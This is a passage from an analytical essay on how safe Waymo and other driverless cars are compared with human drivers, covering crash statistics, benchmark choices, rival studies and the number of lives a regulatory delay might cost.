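At least one more fatal crash has involved a Waymo since then. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. Koopman objects to counting only the crashes that are the robotaxi's fault because of cases like these. A car that brakes unexpectedly might cause many rear-end collisions without being to blame for any of them.

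### Software updates, new roads and shared faults

All of these calculations assume that the fleet's death rate stays constant. But Waymo's software changes often, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after every major update. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update might be responsible. Waymo did not address that suggestion directly, but said that it tests every major update rigorously.

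Resetting the count would make it almost impossible to learn anything about deaths. If Waymo started again every three months, each count would cover about 48 million miles at its recent pace, and human drivers would cover that distance without a death more than half the time. Waymo combines all its software versions, arguing that splitting the data would reduce statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. More than half of its miles were driven after September 2025. But combining versions assumes that no update has made the cars much worse, while resetting doesn't account for how much of the program stays the same. How much the old miles should count depends on what each update changed, which outsiders usually can't tell.

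New roads cause a similar problem. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. A record from those streets is weak evidence about motorways. The human death rate also varies by place. In 2019 it ranged from 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina, with rural roads about twice as deadly as urban ones (Koopman, 2023). The minimum of 275 million miles without a death would rise to 587 million at the Massachusetts rate and fall to 173 million at South Carolina's.

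Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and warned that allowing for uncertainty about it would require even more miles. Chance adds little to that uncertainty, because Americans drive trillions of miles a year. The choice of human benchmark matters far more, and Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer.

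The assumption that deaths are independent may be the weakest, because every car in a fleet may run the same software and share the same fault, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many Waymos stopped where they were and blocked major intersections across the city. A shared fault could kill several people in one day after years without a death. If deaths in a driverless fleet came in groups of five, for example, the same death rate would mean a fifth as many fatal events, and the minimum distance without a death would rise from 275 million miles to about 1.4 billion.

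### Alternatives to counting deaths

The most common alternative is to count injuries. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, an outcome measured in place of death because it is quicker to observe. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so a fleet could demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries after 161 million miles. Waymo chose injuries and airbag deployments for its study of 56.7 million miles partly because that distance was enough for statistical tests on them.

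The Argument and Zipper agree that there are too few deaths to analyse, but disagree mainly about whether injuries can be used instead. The Argument contends that cars which hit far fewer pedestrians and seriously injure far fewer people will almost certainly kill fewer too, and that policymakers routinely act on weaker evidence. Zipper objects that Waymo's category merges deaths with serious injuries, and that the data on serious injuries are more likely to be incomplete. Waymo has a good reason to merge them, though, because counting serious injuries alone would make a car look safe even if its crashes killed people outright.

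Deaths may not fall in proportion to injuries. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier (Waymo says it requires them). Two of Waymo's three crashes that caused serious injury or death were presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe, whereas about one in twelve such crashes would be fatal for human drivers, if the national rate applies in Waymo's cities. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible, because a car that avoids its own mistakes will be left with the crashes that other people cause. Even if all three had been fatal, Waymo's rate would have been 1.1 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers. The injury record is therefore a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but not to predict that they will fall by the same 95%.

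Another approach is to rerun past fatal crashes in simulation with the software replacing one of the drivers. Waymo did this with crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results help estimate how many human crashes the software would prevent, although they depend on Waymo's own reconstruction of how everyone moved. The method can't count the new crashes that the software would cause, and only actual driving can show how rare those are. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had knocked her under it, and a set of human drivers' crashes may include nothing similar.

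Kalra and Paddock also suggest a non-inferiority test, in which a fleet has to show only that it is no more than some small margin worse than human drivers. With a margin of 10%, their formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion for a fleet that is really 20% safer. For a fleet that is 80% safer, the mileage required by the exact test falls only from 580 million to about 525 million, so the method helps less when the cars are much safer. Using it also means accepting a risk that the cars are up to 10% more dangerous than human drivers, and someone has to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

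Bayesian methods start from an assessor's confidence in the cars, based on design reviews, simulation and track tests, and update it as the miles accumulate. In the conservative version, the assessor makes one limited statement, and the calculation assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road driving, that the cars are at least 80% safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that they are exactly 80% safer and a 10% chance that they are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Each mile without a death makes the second possibility less likely. After 86 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% sure that the cars are safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts only 50% sure that the cars are at least 80% safer needs about 340 million, more than the 275 million that Kalra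 and Paddock's method requires. The calculation also assumes that nobody has died, so it would need further assumptions to apply to Waymo.

Most of the saving comes from the initial 90%, which needs evidence. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, agree that road testing alone is impractical and that confidence has to come from somewhere else first. They try to provide that confidence with a model of a car moving at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving fast and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The car may notice the hazard in time, late or not at all, and the model calculates how often an accident follows. The researchers take the movements between states from records of human driving, and the rates of missed hazards from tests of perception software. But every accident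 in the model starts with a hazard that requires braking, so an assessor who based the 90% on it would leave out every crash that starts in another way, including any that the car causes on an empty road.

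## What do driverless cars' crash records show so far?

Deaths in driverless-car crashes are still too rare to compare with human drivers' record, but injuries are common enough. Waymo's figures, by far the largest set, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with the 58 Waymo estimates for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Its cars were in 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with an estimated 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. (These counts are calculated from the percentages and the differences, 55 and 841, that Waymo publishes.) Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer, at 80 instead of 437. Because there were only three serious crashes, chance alone leaves a range of about 85% to 99% around the 95% figure, while the two 82% figures are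 much more certain.

Waymo released these figures in late September 2026, when it also began stating its results as numbers of crashes avoided, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The headline gives the figure as 841 injuries, but it is 841 injury crashes, and one crash can hurt several people. Waymo had not updated the comparison by late November. California's data run to September, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 201 collisions there in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. The state counts any contact, however slight, so there is no comparable figure for human drivers.

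At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes and a 92% reduction in serious ones. The reduction in serious crashes has grown since then because Waymo had recorded three by 220 million miles and no more over the next 51 million, when human drivers would have had about 11. Some of that increase may only reflect delays in obtaining police reports.

### Cities and types of crash

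The overall reduction hides large differences between cities:

| | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

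Most of the difference in the last column comes from the human benchmark, which varies more than threefold across cities, while Waymo's rate varies fairly little. More than half of the 1,024 crashes that human drivers would have had are in San Francisco, so the 82% depends heavily on how dangerous human driving is there. The 65% and 71% from Los Angeles and Phoenix are the more cautious numbers to use when projecting to other American cities.

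Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. Fewer crashes injured people outside the car as well, with 7 injuring pedestrians instead of 93, 9 injuring cyclists instead of 65, and 8 injuring motorcyclists instead of 43. These figures show no sign of a risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some group, such as pedestrians, suffers more. Front-to-rear crashes, which now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, had the smallest percentage reduction, with 88 instead of 169.

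### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that NHTSA has required driverless-car companies to file since 2021. The companies must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, regardless of who was to blame. Until June 2025 they also had to report even the slightest contact, so the raw totals can't be meaningfully compared with police figures for human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

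Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was untouched or properly parked, because police data leave out such vehicles too. The comparison would therefore omit a collision between two other cars that a Waymo caused without touching either.

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records, counting only crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where its own cars drive. It then makes two adjustments that both matter to the result.

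One correction accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo scales up the police count, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

The other adjustment is for location. Robotaxi customers tend to be in dense districts with more crashes, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, reports that the human crash rate on Waymo's San Francisco routes after the commercial launch was over 30% above the county average. If the weighting raised the benchmark by 30% everywhere, dropping both adjustments would still leave a reduction of about 66%.

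The overall result doesn't depend on the correction for unreported injuries, because Waymo doesn't apply it to airbag deployments or serious injuries, and those fell by at least as much. The comparison doesn't correct for time of day, because Waymo lacks the data to match its driving to human driving that way. Waymo's cities also get almost no snow, so the record contains no evidence about winter roads.

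### The IIHS count

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human total. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the insurers' institute, instead removes crashes that a person would never have reported from the driverless total.

The federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 covered 977 incidents after duplicates were merged. Of these, 736 were actual crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. Three reviewers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. They counted 159 crashes as ones that would have been reported, including every "maybe", and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

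Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt in seven more, and counting all seven as injury crashes lowers the reduction to 72%.

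The agreement between the IIHS study's 81% and Waymo's 82% is impressive because the two methods treat minor injuries in opposite ways. The IIHS study's injury-crash rate for Waymo's cars is less than half the rate Waymo reports, and its rate for human drivers is lower by a similar proportion. But both rely on mileage from Waymo, so the IIHS study is more an independent check on the method than on the data.

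The results by city look less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin (3% in the full paper). The Austin figure is based on two crashes, and one fewer would have made it a reduction of nearly half.

Waymo had 25 crashes in San Francisco, so the result there needs a better explanation. A likely one is that police in the area record few minor crashes. Over half of human drivers' crashes in the San Francisco data involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so the total for human drivers probably omits many collisions that only damaged cars. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 0.31 per million miles, 76% lower than the human rate of 1.27. The human data also cover the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo drove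 mostly in the city.

Teoh and colleagues also provide some evidence on Koopman's worry that a robotaxi might brake oddly and cause other people to run into it. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second result narrowly misses statistical significance, but the rate should have been higher than for human drivers if odd braking were a large problem. The results for cyclists are inconclusive. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers had, and the confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many.

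### Insurance claims and the mix of crashes

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police records or on how a company describes its crashes. Swiss Re's study with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found nine property damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo. At human drivers' rates, there would have been about 75 and 25. Two injury claims are very few, but even allowing for chance, the reduction would be at least about 70%. Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured car may be to blame, so they measure how often Waymo's cars cause harm and largely leave out crashes that other drivers cause. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, a separate Swiss Re study found similar reductions as Waymo entered new cities.

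All of these studies need mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares only the kinds of crashes that driverless and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage, so the paper can cover every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang had a language model sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash. The share of driverless crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was less than half the human share, and the share that involved a single vehicle was at most 56% of the human share. This fits the low numbers that Waymo reports for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But a fleet with a milder mix of crashes could still crash often, so the paper is not evidence that driverless cars crash at a lower rate.

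The paper is more useful as a test of the descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the coded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the company's description. Some descriptions also omitted injuries or airbag deployments that the company had entered elsewhere on the form. Jang's criteria classed 26.8% of incidents as reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS team, which used similar descriptions. If that difference applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, the 68% reduction would fall to about 61%.

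### Which human drivers?

Even after these adjustments, Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The benchmark is suitable for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent when they replace a typical mix of drivers, but not for claiming that they drive better than a careful person.

Nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly, but a rough calculation is possible. In the institute's 2020 study of crash causes, incapacitated drivers accounted for 10% of crashes, and perception errors alone for another 23%. Without those crashes, human drivers' injury rate on Waymo's streets would fall from 3.77 per million miles to about 2.5, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The 73% is only a rough guide, because the shares come from old national data on crashes of a particular severity. To account for the whole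 gap, drunkenness and distraction would have to explain over four-fifths of human injury crashes.

When Swiss Re compared driverless cars with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction in injury claims barely changed, and the reduction in property claims fell only from 88% to 86%.

Robotaxis most directly replace professional drivers, and a July 2026 report from New York seemed to show that those drivers were safer than Waymo. The Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile but 1.5 times the rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. It also described the city's for-hire vehicles as "14-times safer"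 than the average New York driver.

The 1.5 came from very few crashes. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported three serious crashes for Waymo over 220 million miles and 16 for the for-hire fleet over 1.75 billion, or 0.014 and 0.009 per million miles. The confidence intervals overlapped, and Nessen acknowledged that Waymo's rate might be comparable to the fleet's. One of Waymo's three was the fatal San Francisco crash. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, notes that the Waymo was empty and that the driver who caused the crash was going 98 miles per hour.

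A worse problem, as an opinion piece in City Journal explained, was that the report defined serious injuries differently for for-hire and other vehicles. For the for-hire fleet, it used the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission records of "critical injury", meaning one that threatens life or is likely to cause long-term disability. For other vehicles, it used a much broader category that included concussions and fractures. The whole city had about 13 serious crashes for each fatal one, but professional drivers had 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones, which should have been a warning. The report's injury data also showed that Uber and Lyft drivers crashed slightly more often than other New Yorkers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were 14 times safer.

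City Journal then assumed that the for-hire fleet had the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as the rest of the city. That implies about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and a rate eight times Waymo's.

The safety analysis was retracted within days over "data discrepancies" in the city's records and differences in its definitions. The revised version, published a few weeks later, found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. The 87% figure is close to City Journal's eightfold difference. Schwartz told Nessen that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound, but there's still problems", and that he expected the cars to become clearly safer than professional drivers eventually. Open Plans now calls Waymo's early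 record "encouraging" on the page for *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, but still asks for a benchmark based on professional drivers.

Vital City, a New York policy journal, considered the comparison still open after the retraction. It is still open for New York itself, because Waymo has never carried passengers there and the revised figures compare its driving in other cities with that of professional drivers in New York. But the injury result does not depend on a handful of crashes, and it favoured Waymo in both versions of the report. Of all the benchmarks researchers have tried, New York's professional drivers give the smallest reduction in injuries, which is still large at 62%.

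### Empty cars, remote helpers and freeways

An empty driverless car has no occupants to injure in a crash. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, and 25 of those 31 had crashes that only damaged property. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars.

Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. The airbag figure, also an 82% reduction, is the stronger evidence because the number of people in the car can't affect it. Jang's data allow a rough correction to the injury figure. Among fairly severe driverless crashes, 28% injured someone overall, compared with 44% when the car was occupied. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger, the company might have had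 about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. This is only an estimate, because occupied and empty cars may drive at different times and in different places.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. Zipper worries that such extra driving could cancel the safety gain per mile. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% for crashes to increase. That understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injuries rose. Congestion could affect other people's crashes too, but robotaxis drive far fewer than five miles for each one they replace.

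Waymo's crash record reflects the work of human helpers as well as software, because a car that meets a situation it can't interpret can ask a remote agent for more information. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California that quarter, about one every 200 miles. This doesn't make the streets less safe than the record suggests, but the result might not hold for a company that cut back on its helpers, or in an emergency when thousands of cars needed them at once.

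The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Waymo halted freeway driving for over two months in 2026. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates. Even on ordinary streets, speed limits differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and none were on roads with limits above 45. Without mileage for each speed limit, researchers can't tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from slower roads. Weighting the comparison by location probably accounts for some of that effect, but not necessarily all.

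Waymo supplies most of the evidence about itself. It files the crash reports, chooses the method and publishes its mileage voluntarily. Hiding injury crashes would be difficult, since they involve other people, police and insurers, and NHTSA can investigate missing reports. Mileage is harder for outsiders to check, but the injury reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports. Waymo also lets anyone download the data behind its results, and some of its methods have passed peer review. The greater risk is in the many smaller choices, such as how to weight locations. The IIHS study is reassuring because its researchers made those choices differently.

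### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

No other company has a crash record comparable to Waymo's. NHTSA requires every operator of driverless cars in the United States to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. The IIHS researchers found 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 for Cruise, but couldn't calculate crash rates without mileage. No one can calculate a rate for Tesla's robotaxis either, for the same reason. Data from Tesla's partly automated cars can't be used instead, because a human driver supervises them and may prevent a crash or stop paying attention. Chinese fleets are outside NHTSA's jurisdiction, and as of December 2025 Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had published both crashes and mileage.

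The limited data on companies other than Waymo suggest that their records differ from Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. T-bone collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. The numbers of crashes are small, the companies drove on different streets, and these percentages don't measure how often Cruise's cars crashed. Jang's result for companies other than Waymo is more favourable. Their driverless cars were still much less likely to hit another vehicle from behind than to be hit from behind, although the estimate is imprecise.

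There is no good reason to assume that one company's safety carries over to another, because companies use different software, sensors and remote support, and they choose different streets. Even within one company, insurers are cautious about applying the record from one place to another. In Jang's pricing model, a city's own crash history gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the rest of the estimate comes from experience elsewhere. For Waymo's four main cities at the time, the weights were only 0.12 to 0.46, because most of the crashes and miles were spread too thinly across places and software versions to determine a price. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons until it had more miles there. Its cars were running in 11 metropolitan areas by 2026, but the published record covers five.

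The similar rates in those five cities are fair evidence that Waymo can enter another warm American city without becoming much more dangerous, but they don't show how safe another company's cars are. A rival that really had 80% fewer injury crashes could probably demonstrate it with about 2 million driverless miles on streets like Waymo's, using the same exact statistical test that requires 580 million miles for deaths. Any company that has already driven that far has not published the mileage needed for the test.

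## What does a year's delay cost in lives?

Waymo's injury record makes an 80% cut in deaths per mile a reasonable assumption for estimating the lives lost to delay, though nobody has yet measured the effect on deaths. Even under that assumption, a year's delay could mean anywhere from about two to tens of thousands of lives lost, depending on how much driving the delay affects.

### From one fleet to the whole country

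Suppose a regulator takes Waymo's fleet off the road for a year. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce 2.3 deaths over that distance, and cars that are 80% safer would prevent 1.8 of them. This estimate is slightly low, because many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, and making any one of them safer can prevent the crash. Counting every fatal crash that the replaced drivers would have been in raises it to about three. The halt would affect injuries much more. Waymo (2026) estimated in March that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or about 45 a year.

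If every car in the country were going to become driverless on a single day, and a new rule postponed that day by a year, about 29,300 more people would die, or 80% of the 2025 toll. That is 16,000 times the number for Waymo, because Waymo drives only about one in every 16,000 American miles. No regulator will face this choice, because people replace their cars over decades. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) argues that robotaxis are unlikely to fully displace privately owned cars for some time, unless costs and technology change greatly.

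A third possibility is that a delay shifts the whole adoption curve, so that driverless cars reach each level of use a year later. Let s(1), s(2) and so on be the lives that the cars would save in each year after launch. With a one-year delay, they save nobody in year 1, s(1) in year 2 and s(2) in year 3. By the end of year T, the loss is

[s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T)] − [s(1) + … + s(T − 1)] = s(T).

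The total loss up to any date therefore equals the number of lives the cars would have saved in the year before that date, if annual road deaths without the cars stay constant. If driverless cars' share of American driving rose linearly to 80% over 40 years, a one-year delay would have led to about 5,900 additional deaths after 10 years and 23,400 after 40. If adoption then levelled off, the loss would stop growing.

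Over the next few years, the loss would be far smaller. Waymo reportedly plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the current mileage per car, the 16,000 extra cars would save about seven lives a year, so postponing the whole expansion by a year would result in about seven more deaths by the end of 2028.

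People often criticise decisions about a small fleet by citing the deaths that would result from delaying the nationwide switch. The Argument's projection of more than 31,000 lives saved a year, for example, appeared in an article against city bans. The national toll is easy to find and multiply, while the effect of one permit takes more work to estimate and is usually tiny. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) describes how supporters of driverless cars harshly criticised the mayor and the governor after New York City let a pilot of eight Waymos expire on March 31, 2026. Eight cars, each driving as much as the average car in the rest of Waymo's fleet, would save about one life every 280 years, and the cars in the pilot had human safety drivers anyway.

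Governor Kathy Hochul had made a more important decision in February, when she withdrew a proposal to permit commercial driverless cars. New York State had 1,011 road deaths in 2025. If her decision, rather than the companies' own costs, delayed the state's adoption of driverless cars by a year, and the cars eventually did 80% of the driving, about 650 more people would die, though it would take decades to reach that total.

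### Extra miles and empty miles

These estimates assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. If robotaxis also increase total driving, the extra travel could easily cancel a small safety advantage. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer than human drivers but increase total driving by 30%, which would raise crashes by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If the cars were 80% safer, the same extra driving would still leave 74% fewer crashes.

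Even with a large advantage, the number of lives saved depends on how passengers would have travelled otherwise. Hubbard's figures imply that 52% of Waymo's miles in California carried a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. If that held for the whole fleet, its 208 million miles a year would include 108 million with a passenger. Human ride-hailing cars also drive empty, for an estimated 40% or more of their miles, according to Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*. At 40%, and with the same death rates as before, the fleet would have these effects:

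| How the passengers would have travelled | Human-driven miles replaced | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| By Uber or Lyft | 181 million | 1.5 fewer |
| In their own cars | 108 million | 0.7 fewer |
| By train, or not at all | None | 0.5 more |

If robotaxis replaced only private-car driving, at least 38% of passenger miles would have to replace such driving for robotaxis to prevent any deaths overall. Waymo replied that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. That doesn't address the last row of the table, because a mile that replaces no driving adds some risk, however few such miles there are.

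Waymo still drives many miles without passengers as it grows. Abdelhalim found that the share of its California miles driven with a passenger rose from 36% in August 2023 to 55–57% by mid-2025 and then levelled off. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's miles in California rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%.

Parking makes a large difference to how far driverless cars drive. An opinion article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) cites a study in which they drove nearly 60% more miles a day when they had no kerb space to wait in. The Hunter College and Open Plans report on New York, as Streetsblog NYC describes it, found that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each passenger mile, compared with 0.49 for New York's ride-hailing cars. Californian robotaxis also spend about 58% of their empty time parked, which would be hard to match in New York. Waymo disputed the report's premise that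 the city's fleet could switch entirely to Waymo cars, but agreed that kerb parking matters.

### Have robotaxis replaced dangerous trips?

There is little direct evidence that Waymo rides have replaced human driving. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared ride receipts from the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Among 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo, Uber trips fell by 13.8%, almost the same as the 13.2% fall among customers who never used it. Their total ride-hailing trips rose by 11%, which suggests that many Waymo rides did not replace other ride-hailing trips. But these were unusually heavy users who chose to try Waymo, and the receipts can't show whether the extra rides replaced driving, walking or public transport.

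Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* argues that robotaxis have not replaced dangerous trips, and notes that San Francisco's road deaths rose from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025. Injuries rose 0.4%, from 2,896 to 2,907 (the article gives 2.6%). But human drivers would have had only about one death over all the miles Waymo drove in California between August 2023 and the end of 2025, so even preventing every death on those miles could not have visibly changed the city's total.

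A Waymo policy manager told Streetsblog that the company wants to get people out of their own cars, but it offered no proof that this is happening. There is plenty of private driving to replace, since 91% of Los Angeles residents in a survey reported by LAist travelled by private vehicle. If robotaxis became cheap enough for households to give up a car, the savings could be much larger than estimates based on today's fleet. Waymo also cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total driving. Those reductions are harder to achieve if strangers don't share rides, and Abdelhalim found an average of only 1.4 passengers per trip, with no sign of an increase.

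Deaths per mile don't reflect the additional deaths that come from extra travel. NHTSA's figures show almost the same rate in 2014 (1.08 per 100 million miles) as in 2025 (1.10), but about 3,900 more people died in 2025, mostly because Americans drove about 10% more. Koopman prefers deaths per person for this reason. The argument from lives saved is about how many people die, so it should use total deaths or deaths per person. But neither measure counts the benefit of the extra trips, which may be large for someone who can't drive.

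### Other ways to prevent road deaths

Zipper's cheaper alternatives include devices that limit a car's speed, traffic cameras, roundabouts and narrower lanes. He writes that these reliably reduce crashes, but doesn't say by how much. He notes that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher car fees and stricter enforcement, but one good year isn't enough to tell how much each measure contributed or how much was luck.

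Differences between American states also suggest how many lives could be saved without driverless cars. Massachusetts had 0.57 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, about half the national rate. If the whole country matched it, about 17,700 fewer people would die each year. But part of the difference probably comes from Massachusetts's denser towns and slower roads, which other states couldn't simply copy.

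Researchers have measured the effects of two other ways to reduce road deaths. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which are about a quarter of all crashes. It would therefore prevent about one crash in eight, but probably a smaller share of deaths. NHTSA cites research in which blood transfusions before arrival at hospital reduced deaths by 37% among trauma patients with severe bleeding.

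Both measures can help people who will never ride in a robotaxi, though neither would prevent close to 80% of road deaths. A measure that cut deaths by 1% nationwide would save about 370 lives a year, 200 times as many as Waymo's current fleet would save if every mile it drove replaced a mile of human driving.

Most of these measures add to the benefit of driverless cars. Waymo argues that private money pays for its cars, and that safer roads and lower speed limits also make its own rides safer. But the savings overlap. If other measures halved the death toll, making every car driverless would save about 14,700 lives a year instead of 29,300, and delaying the switch would lose half as many lives. Together, the other measures and the switch would still save about 33,000 lives a year. Zipper is concerned about political competition. He worries that exaggerated safety claims could help companies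 win a federal law that stops states and cities from managing the cars.

### Backlash and the value of waiting

Early deployment can also change how quickly driverless cars spread later. Bringing the 40-year adoption curve forward by 40 minutes would save about as many lives in the long run as preventing 1.8 deaths a year. Decisions about a small fleet therefore matter mainly because they may speed up or slow down later adoption. This is the best reason to worry about banning a few cars, and also a good reason to worry about releasing them too soon.

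Suppose that releasing the cars a year earlier brings the whole curve forward by a year, but adds a 10% risk of a crash so shocking that governments freeze the technology for 20 years, as Groves feared. That risk would take away two years of adoption on average, more than the one year gained, so early release would lead to more deaths even if the cars were much safer than human drivers. Early release would break even at a 5% risk, or at a 50% risk if the freeze lasted only two years.

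Cruise is the main real example of a backlash, which was mostly limited to that company. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but Waymo's trips in California grew by an average of about 15% a month between August 2023 and December 2025. This is some evidence against a 20-year freeze. However, the pedestrian survived, and the public might react very differently if a shared software fault killed several people in one day.

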